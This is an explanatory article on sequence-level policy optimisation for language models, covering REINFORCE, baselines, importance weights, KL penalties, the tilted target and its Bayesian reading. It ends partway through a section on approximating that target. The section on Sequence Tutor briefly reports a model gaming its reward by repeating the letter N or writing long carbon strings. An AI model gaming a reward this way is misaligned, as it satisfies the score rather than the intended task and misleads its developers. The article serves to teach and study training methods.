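# Sequence-level policy optimisation with soft constraints for aligning language models

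## What does it mean to train a language model on whole responses under a soft constraint?

Sequence-level policy optimisation is a family of reinforcement-learning methods for training language models. The model writes a complete response to a prompt, a scoring procedure assigns it one number, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Sequence-level methods treat the whole response as a single action, whereas token-level methods treat each word or word fragment as a separate action. Both usually include a constraint that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. A soft constraint uses a penalty or a smooth weighting to discourage the model from moving away from that version without forbidding it.

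### Probabilities and rewards

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Reinforcement learning uses the word "policy" for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so $\pi_\theta$, the model seen as a distribution over responses, is the policy. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36. Long responses get absurdly small numbers this way (a thousand tokens at 0.9 each come to about $2 \times 10^{-46}$), so software works with logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

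$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Pretraining fits these probabilities to a large body of human writing. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that internet text contains insults, falsehoods and private data, and that a model that imitates it well will reproduce them. Developers who want something other than imitation need a score for each response, called the reward $r(x,y)$.

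Rewards can come from a reward model, a separate network that predicts human judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four responses and fitted the network to their picks. If $r_i$ is the network's score for response $i$, the predicted chance that a person picks response $b$ is $e^{r_b}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r_i}$ over all four. Labellers can also compare just two responses. Scores of 2 and 1 then mean that people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time.

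The other common source of reward is a checker, a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs generated code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a separate branch of the field, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checker is fairly dependable but works for only a narrow range of tasks. A reward model can score almost anything a person can judge, but its scores are estimates fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and they become less accurate on text unlike the text in that set.

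### One choice or a chain of choices

With either source, the number arrives after the last token and covers the whole response. That leaves two ways to write the problem down.

In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a context, picks a single action and receives a reward, and the episode ends. Here the prompt is the context and the entire response is the action. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) traces this idea to earlier work on interactive machine translation, where researchers treated a full translated sentence as one action and trained on sparse, noisy user feedback with much the same algorithm.

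A Markov decision process is a chain of decisions in which each action leads to a new state. When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero until the model produces the token that ends the response.

Text generation is an unusual decision process because the environment does not react. Each new state is just the previous one with a token added. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) contends that assumptions like these reduce the process to a contextual bandit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, notes that many methods make this simplification explicitly. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) conclude that modelling partial responses is wasted effort because they have no true reward. That seems right for a single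 answer to a single prompt, but less obviously so when a model calls tools, runs code or browses the web partway through, because the outside world then reacts between steps. Lambert thinks discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, may become relevant again in that setting.

### The REINFORCE gradient

Training starts from the expected reward over a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)\Big]$$

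The inner sum runs over every possible response to a prompt. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so for one prompt the gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x)$. Nobody can enumerate all responses, and in this form the sum is not an average over samples either. The chain rule for the logarithm fixes that. It gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and substituting this puts the probability back in front:

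$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,]$$

The average now runs over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$ and responses sampled from the policy. This is the REINFORCE gradient. To follow it, we sample a response, find the change in weights that would make it more likely, and take a step in that direction in proportion to the reward.

The gradient estimate is noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract from the reward a baseline $b$, a number that does not depend on the sampled response. This does not change the expected gradient, because $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. The difference $A = r - b$ is called the advantage.

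A toy case shows how the baseline reduces variance. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one right (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0), and a single weight controls the choice through a logistic function. The policy currently gives the right answer with probability 0.2. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.8 for the right answer and −0.2 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, the average update is $0.2 \times 1 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and the wrong answers, which make up 80% of samples, contribute nothing. With $b = 0.2$, the wrong answers also contribute, and the average is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times (-0.2) \times (-0.2) = 0.16$. The average is unchanged, but the wrong answers' contribution lowers the variance from about 0.10 to 0.06.

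The baseline $b$ can be a running average of all past rewards, which Ahmadian and colleagues mention as an option that takes little compute. A better option is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them with each other. Suppose a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem, two correct with reward 1 and two wrong with reward 0. The group mean is 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. In the leave-one-out version, which Ahmadian and colleagues favour, the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other three, so the advantages are +2/3 and −2/3. Lambert shows that for $K$ responses, the leave-one-out advantages are always the group-mean advantages multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, which is 4/3 here. In both versions, if all the answers to a prompt succeed or all fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that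 prompt.

### When the two views give the same update

In the token view, REINFORCE credits each token with the sum of the rewards from its own position to the end, usually written $G_t$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, $G_t$ equals $r(x,y)$ at every position, so it can be factored out of the sum over tokens. The remaining sum of token log-probability gradients is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which makes the token-level formula equal to the sequence-level one. The two are equal for each sampled response, not just on average, as long as all tokens share one baseline.

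Sequence-level and token-level REINFORCE differ only in notation when responses are sampled from the current model, each response receives a single reward at the end, and there is no penalty. Real training runs rarely meet all of these conditions.

### Samples from an older model

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the policy being updated, and off-policy when they come from a different one. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch of responses (1,024 in the style tasks), with one update per pass. The first update was on-policy, but it changed the model, so the other three were off-policy.

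Training reuses samples because generating them is slow, especially for models that reason at length. Lambert puts these models' answers at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, and a single long answer can leave most of the hardware idle while it finishes. Many systems therefore run generation and training in parallel, generating responses with a slightly older copy of the model. Staleness is how much the policy has changed since the responses were sampled.

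Responses can also be off-policy even when the weights have not changed. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, point out that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights because their numerical routines differ. They split the ratio for a token into a factor for this training–inference mismatch and a factor for staleness. Suppose the generating software gives a token probability 0.50, and the training software gives it 0.48 with the same weights and 0.60 after some updates. The mismatch factor is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, the staleness factor is 0.60/0.48 = 1.25, and the token ratio $\rho_t$ is their product, 1.2.

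Importance weighting is the standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution. The behaviour policy $\mu$ is the model that generated the responses. An average under $\pi_\theta$ equals an average under $\mu$ with each sample weighted by $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\mu(y|x)$. If $\mu$ generates two responses with probability 0.5 each, and $\pi_\theta$ generates them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4. If the first response has reward 1 and the second has reward 0, the weighted average reward is $0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$, the same as the average under $\pi_\theta$.

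### Where the two views part

For a whole response, the exact importance weight is the product of the token ratios, the sequence weight $W = \prod_t \rho_t$, which can become very large or very small when the response is long. A thousand tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a weight of roughly 21,000. With 0.99 each, the weight is about 0.00004. Zheng and colleagues regard the exact sequence-level gradient as usually unusable for this reason. A token-level method would weight each of those tokens by its own 1.01 or 0.99, which is stable but is no longer the exact correction. A third option is the geometric mean of the ratios, the length-normalised weight $s = W^{1/T}$. It is also 1.01 or 0.99 in these examples, but it applies to the response as a unit. On fresh samples all these weights are 1, so the choice makes no difference.

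Clipping, which removes the gradient when a ratio leaves a fixed range, also depends on whether the ratio is for a token or a whole response. If a four-token response has positive advantage and ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.85, and the allowed range is 0.8 to 1.2, a token-level method drops the first token and trains on the rest. A method that clips on the geometric mean of the ratios, about 1.035, keeps the entire response. How often this matters depends on how stale the samples are. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in their preference training and that removing it made no meaningful difference, but their runs stayed close to on-policy. Zheng and colleagues split large batches into many updates on a 30-billion-parameter model. To keep training stable, they needed both clipping and a method that fixes which parts of the network process each token.

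The REINFORCE gradient does not divide by the number of tokens, but many implementations average the loss over the tokens in each response. In an example from Lambert, two responses have equal advantages but different lengths. With averaging, each token in the four-token response receives a gradient of 0.25, while each token in the seven-token response receives 0.14. By the same arithmetic, each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer receives a tenth of the gradient that each token in a wrong 100-token answer does.

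Only the token-level view has room for value estimates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard token-level algorithm of the early years, trains an extra network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the critic from the reward model, which evaluates only complete responses. If the critic's prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.3 after some token, that token can receive a negative advantage even in a response that ends well. In principle this helps, because a single reward per response gives no way to distinguish a good step from a mistake that the response later recovered from. But when Ahmadian and colleagues varied how heavily PPO relied on the critic, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as the reliance grew. Zheng and colleagues leave critics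 out of their analysis because they found reliable ones hard to obtain.

### Two constraints, towards two different models

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$. Two responses at 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.33. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

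$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ is zero when the two distributions are equal. For $\pi$ = (0.9, 0.1) and $\pi_0$ = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37. Swapping the distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters.

The best-known soft constraint in this field subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the expected reward:

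$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, a frozen model and usually the one from which training started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. For a single response the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$. If a response is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the penalty is $1.39\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ a reward of 1 shrinks to 0.86. The ideal policy under this objective is a reweighted copy of the reference, $\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which the next section derives.

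The penalty addresses a weakness of the reward model, which is accurate only near the text that people judged. An unrestrained optimiser will leave that region if higher scores lie outside it. Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in their style tasks, it is the part of the objective that encourages coherent, on-topic text, since the labellers judged only style.

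The other soft constraint keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy $\mu$ to reduce estimation error. Even with a perfect reward, updates are bad if the samples come from a model that no longer resembles the current one, because a few very large importance weights then dominate the average. The constraint can be a KL penalty towards $\mu$ or a gate, which is a smooth function that reduces the influence of a token or response as its ratio moves away from 1. Both are smooth alternatives to clipping, which imposes an abrupt cutoff.

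People confuse the two easily, since both pull the model towards "an earlier version", and at the start of a run the versions coincide. But $\pi_0$ stays put while $\mu$ moves up with every new batch. If each of 100 batches lets some response become 5% more likely, the response ends up about 130 times as likely as at the start without ever breaking the limit. A limit towards $\mu$ is therefore no protection against gradual drift, and a penalty towards $\pi_0$ does not make stale samples safe. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write down a variant of PPO that contains both. Per token, with $\lambda$ for the strength of the limit towards the behaviour policy, it maximises

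$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\rho_t A_t - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)\big]$$

With exactly on-policy samples the $\lambda$ term has nothing to do. The $\beta$ term does its work regardless of where the samples came from.

The last way the token and sequence views can differ is in how they apply the reference penalty. Brown and colleagues note that without discounting, the divergence over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so the objective is the same in both views. A sequence-level method adds up the log-ratios of a response and subtracts the total from its reward, so the whole penalty affects the update for every token. PPO applies a separate penalty at each token, and the update for a token depends only on the penalties from its position onwards. On fresh samples, the two methods give the same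 update on average but differ in noise. Some newer algorithms take the penalty out of the reward and add it to the loss as a separate term, which can change the average update as well as the noise.

### From melodies to human preferences

The penalty comes from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to pretrained sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the prior, and trained another copy to follow rules of music theory. The objective was $\mathbb{E}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}$, which is the penalised objective above with $c$ in place of $\beta$. The share of notes in excessively repeated stretches fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the results to the original network's melodies. A comparison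 model, trained on the rules alone, drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes chosen at random from the 38 possible.

The same work includes an early example of a penalty that was not enough. In a second experiment, the network wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules and earned reward by repeating the letter N or writing long strings of carbon atoms. The researchers had to patch the reward by hand.

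Jaques and colleagues also describe an older method, from Rawlik and colleagues (2012), that used the same mathematics but took the policy from the previous iteration as the prior. So this literature already contained both soft constraints, which differ only in which model is the second argument of the divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues explicitly followed Jaques and colleagues but replaced hand-written rules with a reward model trained on human choices. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When it was tuned with 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Runs with the same $\beta$ could end with quite different divergences from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training, by at most 2% per step, to hold the divergence near a chosen value. They found that letting the policy move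 further from the reference raised the reward but made the text less natural.

According to Lambert, most implementations now keep $\beta$ constant, and many that train on checkable problems have dropped the reference penalty entirely. Control over the ratio to the generating model has instead increased. Lambert reports that the major open-source training frameworks have adopted a cap on the weight that corrects for training–inference mismatch. One of them, Open Instruct, sets the cap at 2.

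## Which model does the penalised objective aim at, and why is finding it variational inference?

For a given prompt, the penalised objective has exactly one optimal policy, the tilted target $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by an exponential of its reward. The same distribution is the Bayesian posterior when the reference policy is treated as the prior and the reward as evidence.

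The running example is a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A is wrong and earns reward 0, while B and C are right and each earn reward 1. The reference policy therefore answers correctly 30% of the time.

### Deriving the tilted target

Suppose that we can set the probability $\pi(y)$ of each response freely, as if the network could represent any distribution. The task is to maximise

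$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

while keeping the probabilities summing to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual device for optimising under a constraint. Add $\kappa\,(1 - \sum_y \pi(y))$ to the objective, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$, and set the result to zero:

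$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\Big) - \kappa = 0$$

Solving for the logarithm gives $r(y)/\beta$ minus a number that is the same for every response. Exponentiating turns that number into a common factor, and the factor has to be whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

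The solution is unique because the expected reward is linear in $\pi$ and the penalty is strictly convex, so the objective is strictly concave.

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential factors are 1 for A and $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for B and C. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 1.48 and 0.74, which sum to $Z \approx 2.92$. Dividing by $Z$ gives target probabilities of about 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25.

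Comparing two responses removes $Z$ altogether:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}\; e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}$$

B and C have equal rewards and keep their 2:1 odds from the reference. The odds of B against A rise from 0.29 to 2.1. A reward advantage of $\beta$ multiplies a response's odds by $e$, about 2.7. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the target, and multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on it as dividing $\beta$ by ten. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

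### How far any policy falls short

A real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, so we also need to know what the objective measures for other policies. Start from the divergence between a policy and the target, and substitute the formula for the target:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big] + \log Z(x)$$

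The first part of the expectation is the divergence from the reference. Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives, for a single prompt,

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved this identity. (Ziegler and colleagues had stated the target in 2019 without deriving it.) Since $Z$ depends only on the reference, the reward and $\beta$, the only thing training can change is the divergence from the target. That divergence is easy to confuse with the penalty, which measures distance from $\pi_0$. Four policies at $\beta = 0.5$ keep the two apart:

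| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.471 |
| Always B (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.609 | 0.195 | 0.680 |
| Reference with A removed (0, 0.67, 0.33) | 1.00 | 1.204 | 0.398 | 0.274 |
| Tilted target (0.24, 0.51, 0.25) | 0.76 | 0.450 | 0.535 | 0 |

In every row, the objective plus half the last column comes to 0.535, which is $\beta \log Z$. The policy that always answers B is never wrong, yet it scores lower than the reference because, at this $\beta$, the penalty for moving so far from the reference exceeds the gain in reward.

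*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that the penalised reward can serve as a score for comparing training methods, because it is a linear function of the divergence from the target. If two runs share a reward, a reference and a $\beta$, the difference between their objectives, divided by $\beta$, is how much closer one is to the target, even if $Z$ is unknown.

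### Strong and weak penalties

As $\beta$ grows, the exponential factors approach 1 and the target approaches the reference. At $\beta = 10$ the target probabilities are about 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, and the best achievable objective is 0.31, barely above the reference's average reward of 0.3.

When $\beta$ is small, the target puts almost all its probability on right answers. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor for a right answer is about 22,000, and the target gives A a probability of 0.0001, B 0.667 and C 0.333. This is almost exactly the reference conditioned on success, with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that whenever rewards are 0 or 1, the target converges to this filtered distribution as $\beta$ approaches 0. The maximum of the objective is then close to $1 + \beta \log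 0.3$, or 0.88 here, which is the full reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the reference.

With graded rewards, a small $\beta$ instead concentrates the target on the top-scoring response. If C earned 0.9 rather than 1, the odds of B over C would be 5.4 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 44,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. A later section covers whether such a target is diverse enough to be worth aiming at.

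For any positive $\beta$, however small, the unique optimum keeps the 2:1 split between B and C. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, any policy that avoids A earns the maximum reward of 1, so always producing B, always producing C and any mixture of the two are equally good. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that the method then reduces to plain REINFORCE, with no safeguard for diversity.

The same $\beta$ also gives very different target success rates on easy and hard prompts. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the target at $\beta = 0.5$ solves it 0.7% of the time, compared with 76% in the running example, so even a perfectly trained policy would almost always fail. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the target's success rate on this problem to 96%.

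### The reward as evidence

Bayes' rule revises a prior over hypotheses by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true, and rescaling the products to sum to 1. The tilted target has this form: the hypotheses are responses, the prior is $\pi_0$, the likelihood is $e^{r/\beta}$, and the rescaling constant $Z$ is what statisticians call the evidence.

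The likelihood of a yes-or-no observation cannot exceed 1, but $e^{r/\beta}$ does whenever the reward is positive. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, therefore require rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the largest possible reward, $r_{\max}$, from every reward meets this condition without changing the target. The likelihood is then the probability, $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, of accepting a response drawn from the reference. In the example at $\beta = 0.5$, A is accepted with probability $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and B and C are always accepted. The overall acceptance rate is $0.7 \times 0.135 + 0.3 \approx 0.395$, and A's share of the accepted responses is $0.095/0.395 = 0.24$, which matches the target. The acceptance rate is the evidence for the shifted rewards. Multiplying its logarithm by $\beta$ and adding back $r_{\max}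 = 1$ recovers 0.535.

This accept-or-reject procedure samples from $\pi^*$ exactly, but at a small $\beta$ it needs about a thousand draws for each accepted answer to the hard problem above. Computing $Z$ directly is infeasible because the sum runs over every possible response. Variational inference is the standard method when a posterior is too hard to compute. It searches a family of tractable distributions for the member closest to the posterior by maximising a lower bound on the log evidence.

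The bound comes from multiplying and dividing by $\pi_\theta$ inside the sum for $Z$:

$$\log Z = \log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y)} \;\geq\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \frac{J_\beta(\theta)}{\beta}$$

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\beta \log Z$ is an upper bound on the objective. The identity shows that the gap is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The distributions that the language model can represent are the manageable family, and training on the penalised reward searches that family for the member closest to $\pi^*$ in this KL divergence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the argument as mathematically the same as the proof that justifies variational inference in general.

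Unlike ordinary statistics, this inference uses no observed data. A developer chose the reward and $\beta$, which is why Fan speaks of a "pseudo-likelihood". The Bayesian reading is more literal in some cases, such as Korbak, Perez and Buckley's example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the target is then exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule gives when the reference model is conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

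### An entropy bonus is a uniform prior

Many reinforcement-learning systems use no reference model and add an entropy bonus to the reward, to keep the policy from settling on one action too early. This is the same problem with a different prior. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_0(y)]$$

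The KL penalty is thus an entropy bonus plus a bonus for text that is likely under the reference. If $\pi_0$ is uniform over $N$ responses, the second bonus is always $-\log N$, so only the reward and the entropy bonus are left to optimise, and the target becomes proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$.

The uniform prior works with three responses but fails with a language model, which can write an immense number of strings that nobody would want. With three responses and $\beta = 0.5$, the target is 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, which is more accurate than before and treats B and C alike. If we add a million strings of gibberish with reward 0, the target under the KL penalty hardly changes, because a pretrained reference gives them almost no probability in total. Under the uniform prior, each has the same weight as A, so the two right answers together get 0.0015% of the probability.

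Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound on the reward lost to an entropy bonus. For a bonus with coefficient $\beta$, one term of the bound is $\beta\,(T \log V - \log N^*)$, where $T$ is the maximum length, $V$ the vocabulary size and $N^*$ the number of optimal responses. With a vocabulary of 150,000, each extra token of length adds about $12\beta$ if $N^*$ stays the same, and less if $N^*$ grows. This is a worst case, and real runs start from a pretrained model and stop long before they reach a uniform-prior optimum. Still, a synthetic test with 100,000 actions matched the prediction, as the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal and gave no gain when 5 or fewer were.

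Length matters because mistakes compound. If the bonus moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability onto invalid tokens at each step, a response of $T$ tokens stays coherent with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 97% after 32 tokens, 60% after 512 and under 2% after 4,096. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On competition mathematics, mild entropy bonuses helped when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried hurt at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a total, the strongest bonus reduced accuracy from the baseline's 64% to essentially zero at a limit of 512 tokens. The range of safe coefficients for the bonus is also narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.001 was safe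 for a 7-billion-parameter model, but 0.005 made the entropy explode by step 40.

Shen, and separately Huang and colleagues, fix the entropy bonus by computing entropy only over the tokens to which the model already assigns the highest probability. This in effect restores some of the information in a pretrained prior. The KL penalty does this more gradually, since it discourages unlikely tokens without excluding them.

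### Is it still reinforcement learning?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley use the Bayesian reading to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, if one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces it every time, which they call distribution collapse. Better exploration does not help, since a policy that had tried every response would still settle on the best one. A perfect reward does not help either, because a model should not always write the same reply, even if it is the best possible one. They argue that the full distribution is useful even for a task like summarisation, where a single best output might seem enough, because it carries information such as how uncertain the model is, and because methods that combine many samples often beat the single most likely output.

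*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports them. It attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and says a KL penalty "merely opposes" that pressure. When several responses tie for the highest reward, though, the objective doesn't require the policy to collapse onto one of them. In the running example, any split of probability between B and C gives the same expected reward, so nothing in the objective restores C if sampling noise pushes the policy towards B.

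They then separate modelling, which means choosing the target, from inference, which means approximating it. The reinforcement-learning framing merges the two. One way to specify a target is to exponentiate a reward. Another, suited to a ban on swear words, is to remove all swearing responses from the reference and keep everything else in its original proportions. Either target can be approximated by training a model or by filtering samples from the reference as it generates. The distinction helps with diagnosis because a bad result may come from a target that misstates what people want or from a policy that has not got close to a good target, and these problems have different remedies.

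They base this conclusion on what they call a double dissociation, in which reward maximisation without divergence minimisation degenerates, while divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning works well. They infer that the method works because it minimises a divergence. On this view, the "reward" $r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ is just a redescription of the divergence objective, and an odd one, because it depends on the policy it is meant to evaluate.

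The identity holds in both directions. The penalised reward and the negative divergence from $\pi^*$, scaled by $\beta$, differ by a constant, so they rank all policies in the same order and have the same optimum and gradient. A reward that depends on $\theta$ would normally add a term to the policy gradient, but Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that here the extra term is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero. The result is REINFORCE with a modified reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same equivalence and describes regularised reinforcement learning as distribution matching. No measurement of the trained model could show whether reward maximisation or distribution matching is the right description.

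The double dissociation has also weakened since 2022. Developers now train models on checkable problems without a reference penalty, and these models are accurate and coherent, though their outputs are less varied. In experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues on formal proofs, a model trained without the penalty did much better than its base model on the first attempt, but the base model did better once each had 16 attempts. The loss of variety is a real drawback of pure reward maximisation, but "degeneration" is too strong a word for it in this setting.

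Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that the Bayesian account gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$ and does not explain why reward tends to grow in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference during training. The tilted targets do follow such a law when the tilt is small, with a gain in reward of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. But that law describes the optimum for each $\beta$, and a policy is not guaranteed to pass through those optima during training.

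The argument makes a good case for naming the target before choosing an algorithm, but it doesn't show that policy gradients are a bad way to reach that target. The choice of framework makes a practical difference for goals that concern the whole distribution. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) wanted a model in which, for example, half of all outputs mention a female character. They found that, of the distributions satisfying this condition, the one closest to the pretrained model $\pi_0$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta\,\phi(y)}$, where $\phi(y)$ is 1 if the text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise. If 10% of the pretrained model's outputs mention one, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so $e^\eta = 9$ and $\eta \approx 2.2$.

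That is a tilted target with reward $\eta\,\phi(y)$ and $\beta = 1$, so a reward for single responses can produce a 50% share of texts with a female character, provided that we work out the right $\eta$ and keep the penalty. Maximising the same reward without the penalty would put a female character in every text. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues wrote that reward maximisation cannot define such goals, but Korbak later wrote, more accurately, that they "cannot be easily defined" this way.

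### Two ways to approximate the target

Variational inference conventionally minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over samples from the policy. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over samples from the target. Both are zero only when the policy equals the target, so a perfectly trained network that could represent $\pi^*$ would reach it under either divergence. However, the two divergences rank imperfect policies differently by how close they are to the target.

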